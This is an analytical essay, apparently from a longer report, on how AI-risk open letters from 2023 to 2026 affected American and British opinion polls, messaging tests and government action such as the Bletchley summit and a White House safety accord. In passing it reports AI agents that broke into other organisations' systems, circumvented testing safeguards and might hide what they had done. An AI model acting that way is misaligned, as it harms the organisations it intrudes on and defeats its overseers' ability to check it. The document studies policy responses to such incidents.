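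*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on METR's assessment, moves within a few paragraphs from a doubling in speed to the expectation that everyone will probably die if AI improves itself this quickly. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.) Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong, that progress could hit bottlenecks and that things might go well. Even so, the second claim goes far beyond the first, and METR's figures cover only the first.

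An example shows how much the new evidence about AI's abilities can raise an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose someone in 2023 thought there was a 50% chance that AI would far surpass people this century, and a 10% chance that it would wipe us out if it did. Ignoring the risk from weaker AI, they would put the chance of extinction at 5%. If the events of 2026 persuade them that AI is 95% likely to far surpass us, and nothing else changes, their estimate rises to 9.5%. Certainty that AI will far surpass us would raise it only to 10%.

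Evidence of AI's ability should now make a person more worried if they rejected the warnings only because they thought AI would never become very capable. But to conclude that extinction is *likely*, they would also have to think that a far more capable AI would probably kill us, and a mathematical proof isn't evidence of that. People who expect superintelligence to be a disaster and people who expect it to cure cancer both predicted rapid progress, so rapid progress doesn't favor either view.

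The speed of progress is somewhat relevant to the 10% figure, because faster progress leaves researchers less time to learn how to control AI. The incidents are more relevant, but the evidence from them is mixed. They show that the leading companies cannot yet make their agents behave reliably, which is a reason to raise the figure. However, they did limited damage, and people discovered them in time to respond. This is only mildly reassuring, because a more capable system might be better at hiding what it had done.

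## Whether the warnings moved the public and governments to act

Signers of open letters usually want an AI company or a government to act. Since 2023 Americans have become more worried about AI, and governments have held summits, issued orders and signed agreements about it. The letters may have contributed to this. But ChatGPT, the far more capable models that followed, and the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 could have had similar effects without any letters.

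### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans six times how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by early August 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. The pause letter and the extinction statement both came out during the rise, so they may have frightened people. But ChatGPT also became famous in those months, and we cannot separate the two possible causes using Pew's figures. Concern did not rise noticeably after the employees' letter of 2024 or the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

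Adults under 30 are an exception. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Their growing worry may therefore have more to do with work than with extinction, which Pew did not ask about.

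#### Extinction in particular

YouGov has asked several times how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the pause letter, it asked 20,810 American adults, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). In November, after the extinction statement, the figure was 43% (YouGov, 2023). A survey at the end of 2024 with very similar wording found 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Concern rose again during 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

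Americans were no more concerned about AI in November 2023 than in April, before the extinction statement, which suggests that the statement did not frighten them for long. The evidence that the letters had an effect is stronger in Britain. YouGov (2023) found a sudden ten-point rise in the share of people there who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, a question it had been asking for six years. It gave both the extinction statement and the progress of AI as likely reasons.

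The American increase since 2023 has also been among liberals, not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. The organisers of the 2025 superintelligence statement had recruited Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, but conservatives were no more worried than before. Conservative concern might have fallen without the two men's support, since a Republican president was promoting AI, but the figures cannot show that.

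#### Why the numbers differ so much

Four polls from the past 14 months seem to differ widely on how many Americans fear an AI catastrophe. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll for Yahoo News. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll of 3,008 registered voters, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults. The fourth is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

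| Poll | When | What people said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Likely to make humanity extinct | 27% |
| *Politico* and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival | 73% |

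Reading this as a rise from 27% to 73% in four months would be a mistake, because somebody who thinks AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity might call that a moderate risk, and be concerned about it, without thinking extinction likely. "Concerned" can also describe either how probable people think a disaster is or how terrible they think it would be.

Quinnipiac repeated one question during 2026. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic both happened between the two polls, so they seem to have had little effect on that judgement. More people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

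Polls on what to do about AI are more consistent. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the *Politico* poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac found that 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down.

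Much of this support predates the warnings of summer 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65%, including majorities of both parties, already thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI.

### Believing a warning and acting on it

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of the two issues that mattered most to them. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI among their top two issues.

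Agreeing with a pollster takes less effort than writing to a legislator or changing a vote, and some of these voters may have answered casually. Others may believe in the danger but think it is far away, or see no candidate who would act on it. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. Jain compares it to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular in advance, but the polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened.

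*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI motivate people to act, using a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

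Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This method only measures how messages compare with each other. A participant who found all four messages persuasive still had to call one the least compelling. Three sentences also cover little of what a campaigner might say about extinction. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme.

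Trippenbach and colleagues recorded what people said would move them, but nobody had to sign or send anything. Their focus groups suggest that jobs, the winning theme, might prompt less action than those answers imply. People cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Internet searches are better evidence of what people do. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both 2023 letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searching takes far less effort than campaigning, but the pattern suggests that a few tragic cases made people more interested in regulation than letters signed by hundreds of famous people did.

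Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they favour the concrete framing that did best in their test. They believe that AI could cause extinction but think that saying so directly puts people off, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things that resemble their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test only compared messages, so it could not show why one did better than another.

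Their plan is nearly the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, since they hope that worry about present harms will lead people to support rules against catastrophe. It could work for measures that help with both, such as independent audits or legal liability. But voters angry about chatbots' effects on children may be satisfied with a law on that issue alone, which would do little to keep a more powerful AI under control.

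### What governments did after the 2023 letters

No leading company adopted the six-month pause. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he criticised the pause letter in the same remarks, so the letter probably was not the reason. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after it was published.

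The letters had a clearer effect on what politicians said. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act answered the pause letter with their own. They found parts of it alarmist but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention, and called for a world summit. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address that September. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it in October, days before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

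These quotations show that the politicians had read the letters and found them useful, but not that the letters changed what they did, because a speechwriter can add a quotation to support a decision already made.

Sunak's government announced the British summit on 7 June, only eight days after the extinction statement. But on 24 May Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. All three signed the extinction statement less than a week later. Their private access to Sunak may have mattered more than their signatures, or the two may have reinforced each other.

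At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not agree to slow AI development. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test models, which was closer to the pause letter's request for outside scrutiny than to its request for a halt.

President Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the summit. It required companies to tell the government about their largest training runs, much as the pause letter had asked governments to track large computing clusters. Science fiction also influenced Biden. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said Biden had also seen fake AI images of himself and heard how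 software could clone a voice.

Much of the government response was easy to reverse. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. At the third international AI summit, in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration.

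### Weapons, whistleblowers and prohibition

Governments responded very slowly to the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, more than eleven years after it was published, they agreed at a UN conference in Geneva to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reports that they had already been discussing the subject for 13 years and that they left open whether the rules would be binding. The talks therefore began before the letter, though the letter probably helped to keep the subject under discussion.

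The employees who asked for a right to warn in June 2024 got part of what they wanted. After press reports about agreements that forbade former staff to criticise OpenAI, the company had already told them in May that it would not enforce those agreements. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, gave legal protection to some employees who report catastrophic risks.

The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence had the least visible effect on policy. Seven weeks later, Trump signed an executive order intended to stop states from regulating AI in ways his administration thought burdensome. In September 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still asking governments to halt the most dangerous kinds of development.

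### From *Pacing the Frontier* to the White House

Governments did much more after *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by AI company employees. But the statement followed the attack on Hugging Face, and ABC7 presented it as a response to the attack. The attack could have prompted both the signatures and the political reaction.

#### The United Nations

On 21 September, Finland and Norway published an international appeal to keep the most advanced AI under human control. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries supported it (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026) and wanted binding safety measures (AFP, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, The Jakarta Post, 2026).

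*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) describes AI's benefits and risks and then cites recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities", which suggests that these incidents were a cause of the appeal. On the same day, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", also in response to the attack on Hugging Face.

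The UN secretary-general's choice of words is a small sign of the employees' influence. In his farewell speech to world leaders, António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). "Pacing" was an unusual word for this idea before the employees' letter, though Guterres could equally have picked it up from Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that month. The day after the speech, Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council and called for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

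Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. The employees had asked his government to support one, so their main request had failed, at least for the moment.

#### The White House Accord

On 14 September, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Fifteen days later, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump considered "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start".

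The companies also promised to work on preventing their tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This promise is much closer to what had just gone wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic than to the employees' letter, which was about automated AI research.

Trump also had domestic reasons to act. Many communities were angry about data centres, and midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Lobbying and donations may help explain why the pact was voluntary. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025. But industry influence does not explain why there was a pact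 at all, since companies that wanted no rules could have asked for no pact.

Trump's position kept shifting. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The Accord nevertheless became more specific in December, when, according to Reuters, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

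#### Letters with and without incidents

Comparing the 2025 and 2026 letters gives a rough idea of how much the incidents mattered. The 2025 statement had far more signatures and a much broader coalition, including people close to Trump, but the federal government did not respond by restraining AI. The 2026 letter had about 1,200 signatures but came a week after a serious incident. Within two months, Trump had gathered the companies' leaders at the White House.

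The comparison is imperfect, because the later signatories worked for the companies concerned and AI was much more capable by then. No similar incident occurred without a letter soon after it, so nobody can say what the attack on Hugging Face would have achieved by itself. Most plausibly, the incident made politicians want to respond and the employees' warnings made the incident harder to dismiss as one company's mistake. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen asking to "pump the brakes" until there were rules, a stronger demand than the employees had made.

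### Whether warnings backfire

Some critics argue that the warnings backfire, either because telling people how powerful AI could become encourages them to race to build it, or because repeated alarms will leave nobody listening when the danger is real.

#### Speeding up the race

Warnings about AI played a part in creating several of the companies now racing to build it. The best evidence comes from Sam Altman, who wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of AGI. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic also grew partly out of worry about AI.

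Earlier warnings spurred AI development mostly through books, blogs and private conversations among people who already cared about AI, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of open letters. By the time of the pause letter, ChatGPT had already given investors and rival companies an obvious reason to hurry, and the letter probably added little.

Governments are a more serious concern because a leader who believes that AI will be enormously powerful may decide either to slow it down or to get it first. Trump's condition about China shows how easily the desire to get it first limits the willingness to slow down. On the day of the Accord, he also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The 2025 signatories had used almost the same word for something they wanted to prohibit, but Trump adopted it as a flattering name for all AI.

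Warnings can also increase distrust between rivals. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China called it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. If Chinese leaders believe the warnings are a trick to hold them back, a joint slowdown becomes harder to negotiate. This is a better argument for involving Chinese scientists, as the organisers of the extinction statement did, than for staying silent, because without public warnings there would be little reason to negotiate a slowdown.

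#### Crying wolf

Some people have already lost credibility by warning about AI. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. It released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have mentioned the episode ever since. In August 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, declared that the "doomer narratives were wrong" because AI had not suddenly raced ahead, though only some of the people warning about AI had predicted that it would.

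Most of the letters do not say when a disaster will happen, so the absence of one so far cannot disprove them. Even an estimate with a date may remain plausible after ten years without a disaster. For example, a reader might think Evan Hubinger's ten-year estimate, treated here as exactly 10%, and a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% are equally likely to be right. Hubinger's estimate implies a 90% chance that humanity survives the decade, and the sceptic's implies a 99.9% chance. If humanity does survive, the reader's confidence in Hubinger's estimate should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

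Few people reason like this, and someone who has seen years of headlines about the end of the world may stop paying attention. Concern about extinction fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024, as we would expect if that were happening. But concern then recovered, so the earlier warnings had not made people permanently ignore new ones.

A warning that prevents harm can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, a problem with how computers handled dates, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that there had never been much danger. The same could happen with the Accord's auditors, because nobody would see an accident they prevented.

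Most Americans do not seem to regard the warnings as a stunt. In the *Politico* poll of September 2026, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they were saying, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. Later that month, Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can think a warning is sincere without trusting the person who gives it to deal with the danger, which may be one reason so many want independent safety standards.
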